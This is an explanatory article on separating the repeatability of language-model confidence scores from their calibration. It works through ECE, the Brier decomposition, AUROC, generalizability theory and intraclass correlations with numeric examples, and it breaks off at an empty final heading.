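# Separating measurement reliability from calibration when scoring language model confidence

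## Repeatability and calibration are different properties of a confidence score

A language model can give an answer with a confidence, a number between 0 and 1 that represents the probability that the answer is correct. Confidence is well calibrated when it matches how often the answers are correct. For example, if a model gives a thousand answers at confidence 0.8 and about 800 are correct, it is well calibrated at that level. Developers use confidence to decide which answers to accept and which to send to a human for checking. Researchers test confidence by comparing it with correctness on questions with known answers, usually using one confidence value per answer, from one prompt in one run.

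Suppose a model answers a question with confidence 0.95, and two more runs of the same prompt give the same answer with confidence 0.70 and 0.85. If the answer is correct (coded 1), the squared differences between confidence and truth are 0.0025, 0.09 and 0.0225. A calibration score that uses only the first run describes that run. It describes the model's usual confidence only to the extent that other runs would give similar values, which we can't determine from one run per question.

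Each such value is a *reading*, and the average that a question's readings would approach over endless runs is its *mean reading*. If the readings are put in a table with one row per question and one column per run, measuring calibration means comparing a column with the answer key, while measuring repeatability means finding the spread along each row, which doesn't require an answer key.

### Where the numbers come from

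The most direct way to get a confidence score from a model is to ask for one. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) asked for a best guess and, on the next line, the probability that the guess is correct. The literature calls this probability verbalized confidence; *stated confidence* is a plainer name. The model produces the number as text, just as it produces the answer, so any randomness in how the software picks the next word also affects the number.

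A second kind skips the request. Language models write in tokens (words or pieces of words) and assign a probability to each possible next token. Token confidence combines the probabilities of the tokens in the answer, usually as a geometric mean so that long answers do not score low merely for being long:

$$c_{\text{token}} = \left(\prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right)^{1/T}$$

Here $x$ is the text before the answer and $y_1,\dots,y_T$ are the answer's tokens. A two-token answer with token probabilities 0.9 and 0.4 scores $\sqrt{0.36} = 0.6$. For a fixed answer and preceding text, the calculation involves no sampling, and its result varies little between runs. Kim and Kang saw differences of at most 0.010 for identical answers, which they traced to scoring several inputs in one batch.

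The third kind of score is agreement, the share of repeated runs that reach the most common answer. When the answers are numbers on a continuous scale, exact matches are rare, so *Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement* (2026) slides a window of fixed width along the sampled values and takes the largest share that fits inside it. Although agreement uses repeated runs, each batch gives only one measurement. If 70% of all possible runs would give the leading answer, the share in a batch of ten independent runs has a standard error of about 0.14, so it will vary from batch to batch.

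*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a hybrid method that stops just before the first decimal digit of the stated confidence, reads the probability of each of the ten possible next digits, and averages the values they stand for, weighted by probability. If "9" has probability 0.6 and "7" has 0.4, the method returns 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.87. A single run would have produced a number in either the 0.90s or the 0.70s.

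Papers differ on whether to score a model's token probabilities or its stated confidence. *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* (2026) argues for probabilities, because they come straight from the model's learned distribution and do not depend on its ability to report its own uncertainty. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, point out that users, and programs that act on a model's output, see only the text. The stated number is therefore the one that matters to them. These arguments concern different uses, and a result for one kind of confidence does not carry over to the other, because a model can have well-calibrated token probabilities and badly calibrated stated confidence, or the reverse.

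### Three scores on five answers

All the standard scores take the same two inputs per item, a confidence $c_i$ and a correctness label $y_i$, which is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. Five items are enough to show the arithmetic.

| Item | Confidence | Correct | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 1 | 0.01 |
| B | 0.9 | 1 | 0.01 |
| C | 0.7 | 1 | 0.09 |
| D | 0.7 | 0 | 0.49 |
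| E | 0.4 | 0 | 0.16 |

**Expected calibration error (ECE)** sorts the answers into bins by confidence, often ten bins of equal width, and averages the gap between accuracy and mean confidence, weighting each bin by its size:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\lvert \text{acc}_b - \text{conf}_b \rvert$$

Both answers at 0.9 are correct, a gap of 0.1. One of the two at 0.7 is correct, a gap of 0.2. The one at 0.4 is wrong, a gap of 0.4. Weighting each gap by its share of the five answers gives ECE = 0.4 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.20. *Calibration of Probabilities* (Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips, 1976), a review of research on human judgment, lists a "mean absolute discrepancy score" from 1961 with the same form.

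**The Brier score** is the mean squared error, with no bins:

$$\text{BS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(c_i - y_i)^2$$

The Brier score here is 0.76 / 5 = 0.152, and lower is better. It is a proper scoring rule: a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. ECE lacks this property. A model that gave all five answers a confidence of 0.6, the overall accuracy, would have an ECE of zero but a Brier score of 0.24, which is worse than 0.152.

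**AUROC** (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) ignores the size of the numbers and looks only at their order. It is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half:

$$\text{AUROC} = P(c^{+} > c^{-}) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(c^{+} = c^{-})$$

Three correct and two wrong answers make six pairs. Five are in the right order and one (C against D) is a tie, which counts as half, so the AUROC is 5.5 / 6 = 0.917. Models tend to repeat a few round numbers when they state their confidence, so it is worth checking how any paper that uses stated confidence treats ties. The formula printed in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gives them no credit. Taken literally, it would return 0.833 for these five items, and for a model with the same confidence everywhere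 it would return zero instead of the usual 0.5.

### What the Brier score contains

In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy showed that the Brier score splits into three parts. Group the answers by their confidence value, so that $n_k$ answers share the value $c_k$ and a fraction $\bar y_k$ of them are correct, and let $\bar y$ be the overall accuracy. Then

$$\text{BS} = \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}(c_k - \bar y_k)^2}_{\text{calibration term}} \;-\; \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}(\bar y_k - \bar y)^2}_{\text{resolution}} \;+\; \underbrace{\bar y(1-\bar y)}_{\text{uncertainty}}$$

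The calibration term measures how far the stated levels are from the accuracies at those levels. Resolution measures how far those accuracies are from the overall accuracy. Uncertainty depends only on how many answers were correct. For the five items, calibration is 0.052, resolution is 0.140 and uncertainty is 0.240, so the score is 0.052 − 0.140 + 0.240 = 0.152.

Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, interprets the first two terms in a way that is easier to remember. If each confidence is replaced by the accuracy observed at that level (0.9 becomes 1, 0.7 becomes 0.5, and 0.4 becomes 0), the Brier score falls by 0.052 to 0.100. That drop is the calibration term, so the term measures how much recalibration could improve the score on these same data. The resolution term is the difference between 0.100 and 0.240, the score of a constant confidence of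 0.6. When confidences take many distinct values and the analyst has to bin them, the three terms computed from bin averages may not add up to the Brier score of the original values.

The terms are also estimates, and the usual formulas tend to overestimate the calibration and resolution terms. Siegert (2013), in *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition*, simulated forecasts whose true calibration term was 0.034 and whose true resolution was 0.029. Over 100 trials with 250 forecasts each, the standard estimates of both were about 0.003 too high on average. With five items, the terms are useful for little beyond showing the arithmetic.

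### A reading is a mean reading plus an error

None of these formulas has a place for the second and third tries. Test theory, the branch of statistics that grew up around educational and psychological tests, does. In the standard account, which Lee and Harris (2025), in *Reliability in Educational Measurement*, set out, an observed score is the sum of a true score and an error. For confidence,

$$c_{ir} = m_i + e_{ir}, \qquad \mathbb{E}_r(e_{ir}) = 0$$

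where $c_{ir}$ is reading $r$ of item $i$, $m_i$ is the item's mean reading and $e_{ir}$ is the error. For the item at the start, the three readings average 0.833, which is an estimate of $m_i$, and they deviate from that average by about +0.12, −0.13 and +0.02.

Errors average zero by definition in test theory, because the true score is the expected value of the observed scores over repeats. The condition is therefore not a strong assumption about language models. If an item reads 1.0 on three-quarters of repeats and 0.6 on the rest, its true score is 0.9, rather than 1.0 with an occasional slip. Its errors are +0.1 three-quarters of the time and −0.3 the rest of the time, which average zero. Errors need not have the same spread on every item or be distributed symmetrically, and on a scale that stops at 1 they often cannot be symmetric.

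"True score" is a misleading name here because the mean reading can be wrong. If a model is overconfident on every run, $m_i$ includes that overconfidence. Lee and Harris similarly note that a systematic bias can reduce a test's validity (whether it measures what it should) without affecting its reliability. The mean reading also depends on what counts as a repeat, since reruns of one prompt can give a different average from several wordings of it.

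### Two meanings of "reliability"

In test theory, "reliability" means consistency over repeated measurement, but weather forecasters use the word for calibration. Bröcker (2008), in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores*, calls a forecast reliable if rain falls on a fraction $p$ of the occasions when the forecast was $p$, and Murphy called his calibration term "reliability". Machine learning inherited the forecasters' usage in the "reliability diagram", a plot of accuracy against confidence.

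Research on human probability judgment uses "reliability" to mean both calibration and repeatability, the test-theory sense. Lichtenstein and colleagues listed it among the names then in use for calibration, along with "realism" and "external validity". Wallsten and Budescu (1983), in *State of the Art—Encoding Subjective Probabilities*, reviewed the reliability of such judgments separately from their external validity. *An evaluation of the reliability of probability judgments across response modes* also used the test-theory sense when it compared numerical probabilities, pie diagrams and odds.

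Language-model research has also given "reliability" a broader meaning. Rabanser and colleagues, who study AI agents (systems that carry out tasks in many steps), use it to cover consistent behaviour across runs, robustness, predictability and safety, with calibration under predictability. Their overall score averages the first three, so it can rise because an agent became more repeatable or because its confidence became better calibrated. The score therefore doesn't separate the two properties, though it may suit someone deciding whether to deploy an agent. From here on, "reliability" means only repeatability, and "the calibration term" means Murphy's first term.

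Psychologists who work with language models have adopted test theory's sense of reliability. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) treats independent runs of one prompt as test-retest reliability and equivalent wordings as parallel forms. It adds that repeated runs are still needed when the temperature (which controls randomness in sampling) is set to 0, because floating-point arithmetic and unannounced model updates can still change the output.

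### Four combinations

A small constructed example shows that either property can occur without the other. Half the questions are easy, and the model gets 90% of them right. The other half are hard, and it gets 50% right. The answers are the same in every version of the example, and only the confidence readings differ. Overall accuracy is therefore always 0.7, and the uncertainty term is always 0.21. In the noisy versions, an easy question gets the higher reading three times out of four and a hard question gets it one time in four, whether or not the answer is correct.

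| | Easy questions read | Hard questions read | Calibration term | Resolution | Brier | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeatable, calibrated | 0.9 always | 0.5 always | 0 | 0.04 | 0.17 | 0 | 0.74 |
| Repeatable, miscalibrated | 1.0 always | 0.8 always | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.74 |
| Noisy, calibrated | 0.8 mostly, else 0.6 | 0.6 mostly, else 0.8 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.62 |
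| Noisy, miscalibrated | 1.0 mostly, else 0.6 | 0.6 mostly, else 1.0 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.22 | 0.10 | 0.62 |

The second row is the familiar thermometer that always reads two degrees too high, an example in Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on AI measurement. Small language models may come close to it. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), instruction-tuned models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, asked simply for a percentage, report near-maximum confidence on more than 90% of items, whether or not the answer is right. That is a finding about many items and not about reruns, but numbers pressed against the top of the scale have little room to move. (They also barely distinguish one item from another, which is why the usual reliability coefficients can still come out low.)

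In the third row, an easy question may score 0.8 today and 0.6 tomorrow, yet the scores are calibrated. Three quarters of the 0.8 scores come from easy questions and one quarter from hard ones, so the share correct is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.80. At 0.6 the shares are reversed, and the same sum gives 0.60. Scores from single runs are therefore calibrated, but mean scores over repeated runs are not. The means are 0.75 for easy questions and 0.65 for hard ones, while the accuracies are 0.9 and 0.5.

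Schroeder and Wood-Doughty (2024) draw the same distinction in *Can You Trust LLM Judgments?*, noting that even a perfectly calibrated model can be unreliable. Noisy confidence scores can still be useful, since someone who accepts every answer scored 0.8 will be right 80% of the time. The Stanford chapter's claim that a randomly fluctuating thermometer cannot be accurate in any useful sense is therefore too strong for confidence scores. The noise does reduce resolution, from 0.04 to 0.01, and Bröcker proves that, in general, randomising a forecast can never raise its resolution. Noise also makes decisions based on the scores less repeatable. If every answer scored below 0.7 goes to a human, a quarter of the easy questions will go to the human on any given run, and a different quarter on the next.

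The two miscalibrated rows have the same Brier score, 0.22, for different reasons. Recalibration would lower the repeatable model's score to 0.17, but the noisy model's only to 0.20. Yet the noisy model has the lower ECE, 0.10 against 0.20. Telling the noisy model from a repeatable one requires running the questions more than once. In a single run, a perfectly repeatable model that always gave 1.0 to one fixed mixture of easy and hard questions and 0.6 to the rest could produce the same confidences and correctness labels.

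## Deciding what counts as a repeat of the same measurement

Anyone who runs the questions twice has to decide what may change between runs. The prompt could stay the same, a synonym could replace one word, or the model could generate a new answer. Classical test theory gives little help because, as Verhelst (2004) points out in *Generalizability Theory*, it explains error through repeated observations under "similar" conditions without defining "similar". His example is a student who takes every test at a noisy school. The noise is constant, so it lowers the student's true score and adds nothing to the error. If the student took some of the tests in a quiet room, the noise would make the scores vary and would count as error.

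Suppose one phrasing of the confidence request adds 0.1 to every reading. If every repeat uses that phrasing, the mean reading will include the extra 0.1, and more repeats won't reveal it. But if the phrasing varies between repeats, the 0.1 adds to the spread of the readings. Reliability therefore has no single value until the evaluator specifies which changes should not affect confidence.

### Reruns, rewordings and new scales

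Rerunning the same prompt on the same answer with the same settings is the least disputable repeat. Nothing that bears on the answer's truth has changed, so any difference in the confidence score is measurement error. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* advises researchers to account for caching by the companies that serve the models. If a second request returns a stored copy of the first response, the scores will match even though the model didn't run again. The workflow also favours access that lets researchers choose an exact model version, because an update between runs would mean comparing two different models.

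Rewording the confidence request also leaves the facts unchanged, so "How likely is it that this answer is correct?" and "What is the probability that this answer is right?" call for the same number. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) treats prompt variants as interchangeable only if they keep the same task, inserted content, answer format, level of reasoning and scoring method. A variant that tells the model to reason step by step before giving its number changes the level of reasoning, so Messing would treat it as a separate factor. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) tried a paraphrase and a reversal. The reversal asked for the probability that the answer was wrong and subtracted it from 1, which is a fair repeat because the two probabilities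 must add up to 1.

Rewording the question is riskier because a paraphrase can make it easier or more ambiguous, and confidence should then change. Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Enough*, tested ten confidence methods on 11 language models. To avoid ambiguity, they left the questions unchanged and reworded only the instructions, using ten variants such as "answer the question" and "provide an answer to the question". Some evaluators need to generalise over phrasings of the question itself, perhaps because users will phrase it differently. They should first check that every paraphrase has the same correct answer.

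Asking for confidence on a different response scale does not count as repeating the same measurement. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) used several formats, including an integer from 0 to 100 and a choice between answering and passing, with 1 point for a correct answer, −2 for a wrong one and 0 for a pass. If the model has probability $p$ of being correct, answering has an expected score of $p - 2(1-p)$, which is positive only when $p$ is above two-thirds. The choice therefore shows at most whether the model's confidence is above or below two-thirds, and only if the model weighs the penalty properly. The study concluded that stated confidence varies with the format and cannot be treated as a stable property of the model.

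Psychologists have long distinguished these two kinds of agreement. Campbell and Fiske, in their 1959 multitrait-multimethod matrix, counted agreement within one method as reliability and agreement between different methods as evidence of validity. In their invented data, one trait has a reliability of 0.89 within a method and a correlation of 0.57 across two methods. Pooling the two into a single coefficient would hide this difference, so it is better to report agreement across scales separately.

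### Why the answer should stay fixed

Generating a new answer changes what the confidence refers to. Suppose a model gets a question right in 70% of runs, and always gives its right answers a confidence of 0.9 and its wrong answers 0.3. If the evaluator saves one answer and repeats only the confidence request, the confidence never changes. If each run produces a new answer, the confidence varies between 0.9 and 0.3, with a standard deviation of 0.27. Treating that spread as measurement error would make the confidence look unreliable, even though users want a model to be less confident in its wrong answers. Xia and colleagues require confidence to stay the same when two answers mean the same thing and to change when the meaning changes.

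The two designs are easy to confuse because they produce tables of the same shape. Verhelst describes a contest in which a jury scores young musicians on several pieces. Each musician could play each piece once for the whole jury, or play it again for each juror. The analysis is the same either way, but the results mean different things. With a single performance, a bad day lowers every juror's score together, and the spread between jurors shows only how they differ over that performance. Five confidence readings of one saved answer are like five jurors scoring one performance, whereas taking each reading from a new answer mixes differences between the answers with noise in the readings.

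The simplest way to hold the answer fixed is to save it and request confidence in separate calls, as Meyer and colleagues did. This measures confidence requested afterwards, which can differ from a number the model gives along with its answer. To repeat the measurement of a number given with the answer, an evaluator can supply the saved answer as the beginning of the model's output and let the model write only the number, if the software allows it. When Xia and colleagues tested rewordings, they let the model answer under every wording, then compared confidence only among answers that a second model, GPT-4o, judged equivalent to the answer under the default wording. With this method, questions on which the model's answer changes with the wording contribute fewer readings.

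### Confidence in a response and confidence on a question

For some purposes the variation between answers is itself of interest. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *On Calibration of Large Language Models*, separate two targets. *Response calibration* concerns one answer that the model has already produced: among answers with confidence $p$, a fraction $p$ should be correct. *Capability calibration* concerns the question. Its target is the model's expected accuracy, the share of correct answers over endlessly many responses to the same question:

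$$\mu(x) = P_{\hat y \sim f(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\hat y \text{ is correct for } x\right]$$

Here $x$ is the question and $\hat y$ is a response drawn from the model $f$. Confidence is perfect in this sense when it equals $\mu(x)$.

In the example above, $\mu$ is 0.7. The model's readings average 0.72 over many new answers, so an evaluator could replace each one with 0.72, though whether that helps depends on the target.

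| Confidence | Mean squared error against each response's correctness | Mean squared error against expected accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 if right, 0.3 if wrong | 0.034 | 0.076 |
| 0.72 always | 0.210 | 0.0004 |

Averaging confidence over new answers makes its error about six times larger when predicting whether the response at hand is correct, but nearly eliminates its error when predicting the model's accuracy on the question. Yang and colleagues prove that these two errors differ by exactly the variance of correctness if confidence doesn't depend on which answer the model gives. In the second row, that variance is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, so the error for the question is 0.2104 − 0.21 = 0.0004. The theorem doesn't apply to the first row because confidence there depends on the answer.

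A simulation by Xia and colleagues shows how much the choice of target can change the assessment of a confidence estimator. They assigned random difficulties to 100,000 simulated questions, drew ten answers to each, and scored an estimator that reports the question's true chance of being answered correctly, regardless of the answer given. It had an ECE of 0.01, a Brier score of 0.17 and an AUROC of 0.83. They consider such an estimator uninformative in practice because it assigns the same confidence to right and wrong answers to the same question. It is flawless by Yang and colleagues' definition, under which the whole Brier score is variance of correctness.

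The view of Xia and colleagues is the better one for deciding whether to accept an existing answer. Capability calibration suits decisions made before any answer exists, such as how many attempts to allocate to each question. In one test, Yang and colleagues predicted the chance that at least one of 64 attempts at a mathematics problem would succeed. For Qwen3-8B, predictions based on perfect knowledge of whether one sampled response was correct had a mean squared error of 0.154. A simple predictor that they trained on the model's internal activations to estimate expected accuracy had an error of 0.013.

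The choice also affects how to collect the data. Yang and colleagues showed only the question when asking for confidence, and they estimated expected accuracy from 100 responses per question, with a standard error of at most 0.05. Rerunning or rewording the confidence request still counts as a repeat in this design, because the responses are used only to estimate the accuracy that the confidence should match.

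### Fixed and random facets

Generalizability theory, which extended test theory in the 1960s and 1970s, makes these choices part of the method. A *facet* is a set of similar conditions of measurement, such as runs, wordings or response scales. A facet is *fixed* if the evaluator cares only about the conditions used, and *random* if those conditions stand in for a larger collection, called a universe. Brennan (1992), in *An NCME Instructional Module on Generalizability Theory*, stresses that the investigator, not the theory, decides which conditions belong to the universe.

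Brennan's example shows how deciding what counts as a repeat changes a reliability coefficient. Students write essays on three topics, and two raters score them. Of the variance that matters for comparing students, 0.25 comes from differences in general writing ability, 0.05 from students doing better on some topics than on others, and 0.04 from raters and leftover error. An investigator who wants to generalise to other topics counts the 0.05 as error and gets a coefficient of 0.25 / 0.34 = 0.74. One who will always use the same three topics counts it as a real difference between students and gets 0.30 / 0.34 = 0.88 from the same data, but can't draw conclusions about other topics.

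The same arithmetic applies to confidence, with answers in place of students and wordings in place of topics. An evaluator can always raise the coefficient by fixing more facets, but fixing every facet makes error zero by definition, which Brennan calls nonsensical. At least the run has to vary. Token confidence in a saved answer barely changes between runs, so if only the run varies, reliability will be near-perfect and the evaluator will learn little. Wording is the more useful facet to vary in that case.

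Researchers differ in what they treat as fixed or random because they want to draw different conclusions. Messing treats questions and wordings as random but the model as fixed, since evaluators usually pick a model on purpose. In *Knowledge without Wisdom*, Hardy and Kim (2026) had 16 models rate transcripts of school lessons and treated models as random too, because they wanted to study errors that language models share. The US standards agency NIST makes a similar distinction for questions in its 2026 work on AI evaluation, where "benchmark accuracy" refers to a fixed set of questions and "generalized accuracy" to the wider population of questions that the set represents.

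The evaluator must also decide which things the measurements should distinguish. In *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026), these are AI systems, because benchmarks exist to compare them. The reliability coefficient for confidence usually concerns items, each a question with its saved answer. A high value means that the readings separate items consistently, but they may still not separate models.

### What a one-call deployment needs

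An engineer might object that none of this matters to a product that uses one prompt and makes one call per question. The user acts on a single reading, noise included, so the relevant ECE is the one computed from single readings rather than from averages of ten, which the product never shows. Xia and colleagues accept much of this objection. They consider the traditional calibration metrics sufficient where prompts are fixed and answers vary little.

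The objection is right about that product. Even the noisy but calibrated model in the previous section would serve its users well. Repeats aren't needed to estimate how much an average such as the Brier score would vary in a new evaluation. If the questions are a random sample of what users ask, and the runs are independent, the spread across questions already includes the run noise. The evaluation must use the product's wording, scale, temperature, model version and way of producing answers. Without repeats, it can't show whether a user who asks twice would get the same advice.

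A calibration score obtained with one way of asking for confidence doesn't describe the model in general. Meyer and colleagues scored the same 99 answers from DeepSeek Flash twice. The ECE was 0.029 when the model gave its confidence along with the answer and 0.133 when a second call asked for it. Only nine of the answers were wrong, so both figures are rough, but differences in accuracy can't explain the gap because the answers were the same. Someone could report either figure in a table as "the ECE of DeepSeek Flash". Rewording the second call also reversed the order of two models on AUROC. Under the original wording, DeepSeek Flash scored 0.920 and Claude Sonnet 5 scored 0.959. DeepSeek Flash scored higher than Claude Sonnet 5 under the paraphrase, though with so few errors the reversal could be chance.

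Adding questions narrows the margin of error around the result for one wording but doesn't change the difference between that wording and others. Messing found this pattern in data from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on models' answers. Conventional 95% intervals, which ignore variation in the measurement procedure, contained the true value less often as the number of items grew.

A different mistake is to compare two wordings item by item with only one run of each, which makes run noise look like an effect of wording. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) likens treating one output as typical of a prompt to the "fixed-effect fallacy" in psychology, in which researchers treat a sampled condition as if it were fixed. A claim that generalizes across wordings therefore needs several wordings and more than one run of each. Messing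 suggests a small pilot that varies whatever will vary in deployment, to find out which factors matter before running a full design.

| Intended claim | What must vary | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| This product's confidence is calibrated for its users | Questions, with one run each | Wording, scale, settings, way of producing answers |
| This prompt gives repeatable confidence in a given answer | Questions and runs | Answer to each question, wording, scale |
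| The model's confidence in its answers is calibrated on this scale, however one asks | Questions, runs and wordings of the request | Answer to each question, scale |
| The same, on any scale | Questions, runs, wordings and scales, with agreement across scales reported separately | Answer to each question |
| The model knows how often it will get a question right | Questions, runs and wordings of a request that shows no answer; new answers, to estimate expected accuracy | Scale, settings for generating answers |

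## Collecting repeated readings and computing their reliability

Suppose an evaluator wants to know how repeatable a model's confidence is across different wordings of the request, using one response scale. The evaluator saves 200 answers, writes four wordings of the confidence request, and sends each wording twice for every answer, which takes 1,600 calls. Statisticians call this a crossed design because it pairs every answer with every wording. In a nested design, each answer would have its own wordings, so a high average could mean either that the model is confident in that answer or that those wordings tend to produce high numbers. Lee and Harris generally prefer crossed designs because they allow a separate estimate of every source of variance.

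Each wording needs at least two runs, because a single run of each can't separate a wording's effect on an answer from random variation between runs. *Evaluating Nonuniform Dependability Across Response Conditions* (2026), a study of automated essay scoring, had 14,400 scores but only one for each combination of student, task and scoring method, so its analysis could not separate the most complex interaction from random error. In a simulation by Stanford AIMS Lab, single trials badly inflated the estimated interaction, and the estimate approached the true value only as the number of trials grew.

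Each call should open a new session, so that the model can't see its earlier readings, and should produce a new reply rather than return a stored one. According to *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, OpenAI and Anthropic did not return stored replies themselves when it was written, but proxies, middleware and local software can. Researchers can prevent this by switching off response caching or adding a unique identifier to each prompt. Prompt caching is harmless because it stores only the processed input. Long replies that match word for word at a high temperature are better evidence of response caching than identical numbers, which can recur because models favour round numbers.

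Some replies will be refusals or contain no readable number. The evaluator should keep the raw text, mark the reading as missing and count the failures under each wording. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, scored timeouts and failed runs as wrong answers. That makes sense for correctness, since a user whose request fails gets nothing, but there is no equivalent default for confidence. If the other readings for an answer are 0.9, recording a refusal as 0 would create a large disagreement even though the model never reported low confidence.

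If refusals cluster on answers with unstable readings, dropping every answer with a missing reading will make the remaining answers look more repeatable than the full set. *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (2026), which used three annotators per item, computed its coefficients from items with all three ratings. It warned that the coefficient for a three-rating average does not directly describe the few items that had only two.

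### Splitting the variance

A reading of answer $i$ under wording $w$ in run $r$ is a sum of five parts:

$$c_{iwr} = \mu + a_i + b_w + d_{iw} + e_{iwr}$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall average, and $a_i$ is the answer's mean reading minus $\mu$. The wording adds $b_w$ to every answer's reading and a further $d_{iw}$ to this answer's reading. The remainder, $e_{iwr}$, is run-to-run error. The variances of the last four parts are the *variance components*. Suppose their true values are 0.030 for items, 0 for wording, 0.006 for item-by-wording and 0.004 for runs. A wording component of 0 means that no wording gives higher readings on average, although wordings still raise the readings for some answers and lower them for others.

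The classical method estimates the components from mean squares. The mean square for runs is the variance of the two readings in each answer-and-wording cell, averaged over all 800 cells. For items, it is the variance of the 200 answer averages, multiplied by eight, the number of readings in each average. For wordings, it is the variance of the four wording averages, multiplied by 400 for the same reason. The item-by-wording mean square uses what remains of each cell average after removing the effects of the answer and the wording.

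| Mean square | Expected value | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Items | $\sigma^2_e + 2\sigma^2_{iw} + 8\sigma^2_i$ | 0.256 |
| Wordings | $\sigma^2_e + 2\sigma^2_{iw} + 400\sigma^2_w$ | 0.016 |
| Item-by-wording | $\sigma^2_e + 2\sigma^2_{iw}$ | 0.016 |
| Runs | $\sigma^2_e$ | 0.004 |

The variance components are calculated from the bottom row up. Run variance is 0.004, item-by-wording variance is (0.016 − 0.004) / 2 = 0.006, wording variance is (0.016 − 0.016) / 400 = 0, and item variance is (0.256 − 0.016) / 8 = 0.030. Real data will not match the expected values exactly, so a subtraction can give a negative estimate. The essay-scoring study followed the usual practice of setting negative estimates to zero.

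These formulas work poorly when readings are missing, and a mixed-effects model handles the gaps better. Messing fits one by restricted maximum likelihood with the R package lme4, using separate random effects for items, prompt variants and their interactions.

The subtractions matter most when there are few runs. Averages of noisy readings vary more than the true means do, so the plain variance of the averages is too large. Mustahsan and colleagues' formula for between-question variance leaves out the correction. The error is negligible for most of their results, which come from 64 runs per question, but with two runs per answer the same formula would give pure noise a reliability of 0.33.

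### Reliability of one reading and of an average

The *intraclass correlation coefficient* (ICC) is the usual reliability coefficient for repeated measurements. Liu, Hong and Tong (2026), in *Beyond Point Estimates*, define it as the share of total variance that comes from differences between the things measured:

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}} + \sigma^2_{\text{error}}}$$

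For one reading under a randomly chosen wording, the error variance is the item-by-wording variance plus the run variance, so the ICC is 0.030 / (0.030 + 0.006 + 0.004) = 0.75.

Averaging readings divides the variance of each error component by the number of separate draws of that component. Four runs of one wording contain four draws of run error but only one draw of the wording's effect on the answer. Four wordings with one run each contain four draws of both.

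| Readings averaged | Error variance | Reliability over wordings |
|---|---|---|
| One reading | 0.006 + 0.004 = 0.010 | 0.75 |
| Four runs of one wording | 0.006 + 0.001 = 0.007 | 0.81 |
| Endless runs of one wording | 0.006 | 0.83 |
| Four wordings, one run each | 0.0015 + 0.001 = 0.0025 | 0.92 |

Running four wordings once each takes the same number of calls as running one wording four times, and it gives higher reliability than any number of runs of one wording could. In generalizability theory, estimating the variance components is called a G study, and this kind of projection is called a D study, short for "decision study".

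If a product will only ever use one prompt, wording is a fixed facet. The item-by-wording variance then no longer counts as error, and one reading has a reliability of 0.036 / 0.040 = 0.90. Someone who reran only a single prompt would also get about 0.90, but could not tell from those data that the reliability for generalising to other wordings is 0.75.

Cached replies distort some of these figures but not others. If every second run were a copy of the first, the estimated run variance would be 0, and the 0.004 would be counted as item-by-wording variance instead. The reliability for a fixed wording would rise from 0.90 to 1. The reliability of one reading over wordings would stay at 0.75, so an evaluator who looked only at that figure would not notice the caching.

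An older shortcut predicts the reliability of an average from a single coefficient. Charles Spearman and William Brown each published it in 1910. If one reading has reliability $\rho$, the average of $k$ readings has reliability

$$\rho_k = \frac{k\rho}{1 + (k-1)\rho}$$

In *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, for example, a single rating of one trait had an ICC of 0.700. For the average of three ratings, the formula gives 2.1 / 2.4 = 0.875, which matches the value the study reports.

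The Spearman-Brown formula assumes that each repeat brings a new, independent error. If a single reading has a reliability of 0.75, the formula gives 0.92 for four readings. This is correct if each reading uses a different wording, but four runs of one wording have a reliability of only 0.81. Starting from 0.90, the formula gives 0.97 for four runs, which is correct only for claims about that one wording. The formula can also be solved for the number of readings needed to reach a target reliability. Starting from 0.75, three wordings are enough to reach 0.90.

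Papers sometimes report only the coefficient for an average, which is the more flattering one. *Can We Trust AI-Inferred User States* (2026) gives both for models that classified users' states in four repeated runs. Single-run ICCs were between 0.93 and 0.99 for several measures, while the coefficients for four-run averages were above 0.999. The study treats the single-run figure as the realistic one for systems that make one pass. (By the Spearman-Brown formula, an average of four can exceed 0.999 only if a single run exceeds 0.996, so the two ranges can't describe all the same measures.)

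### Why a high correlation can hide a shift

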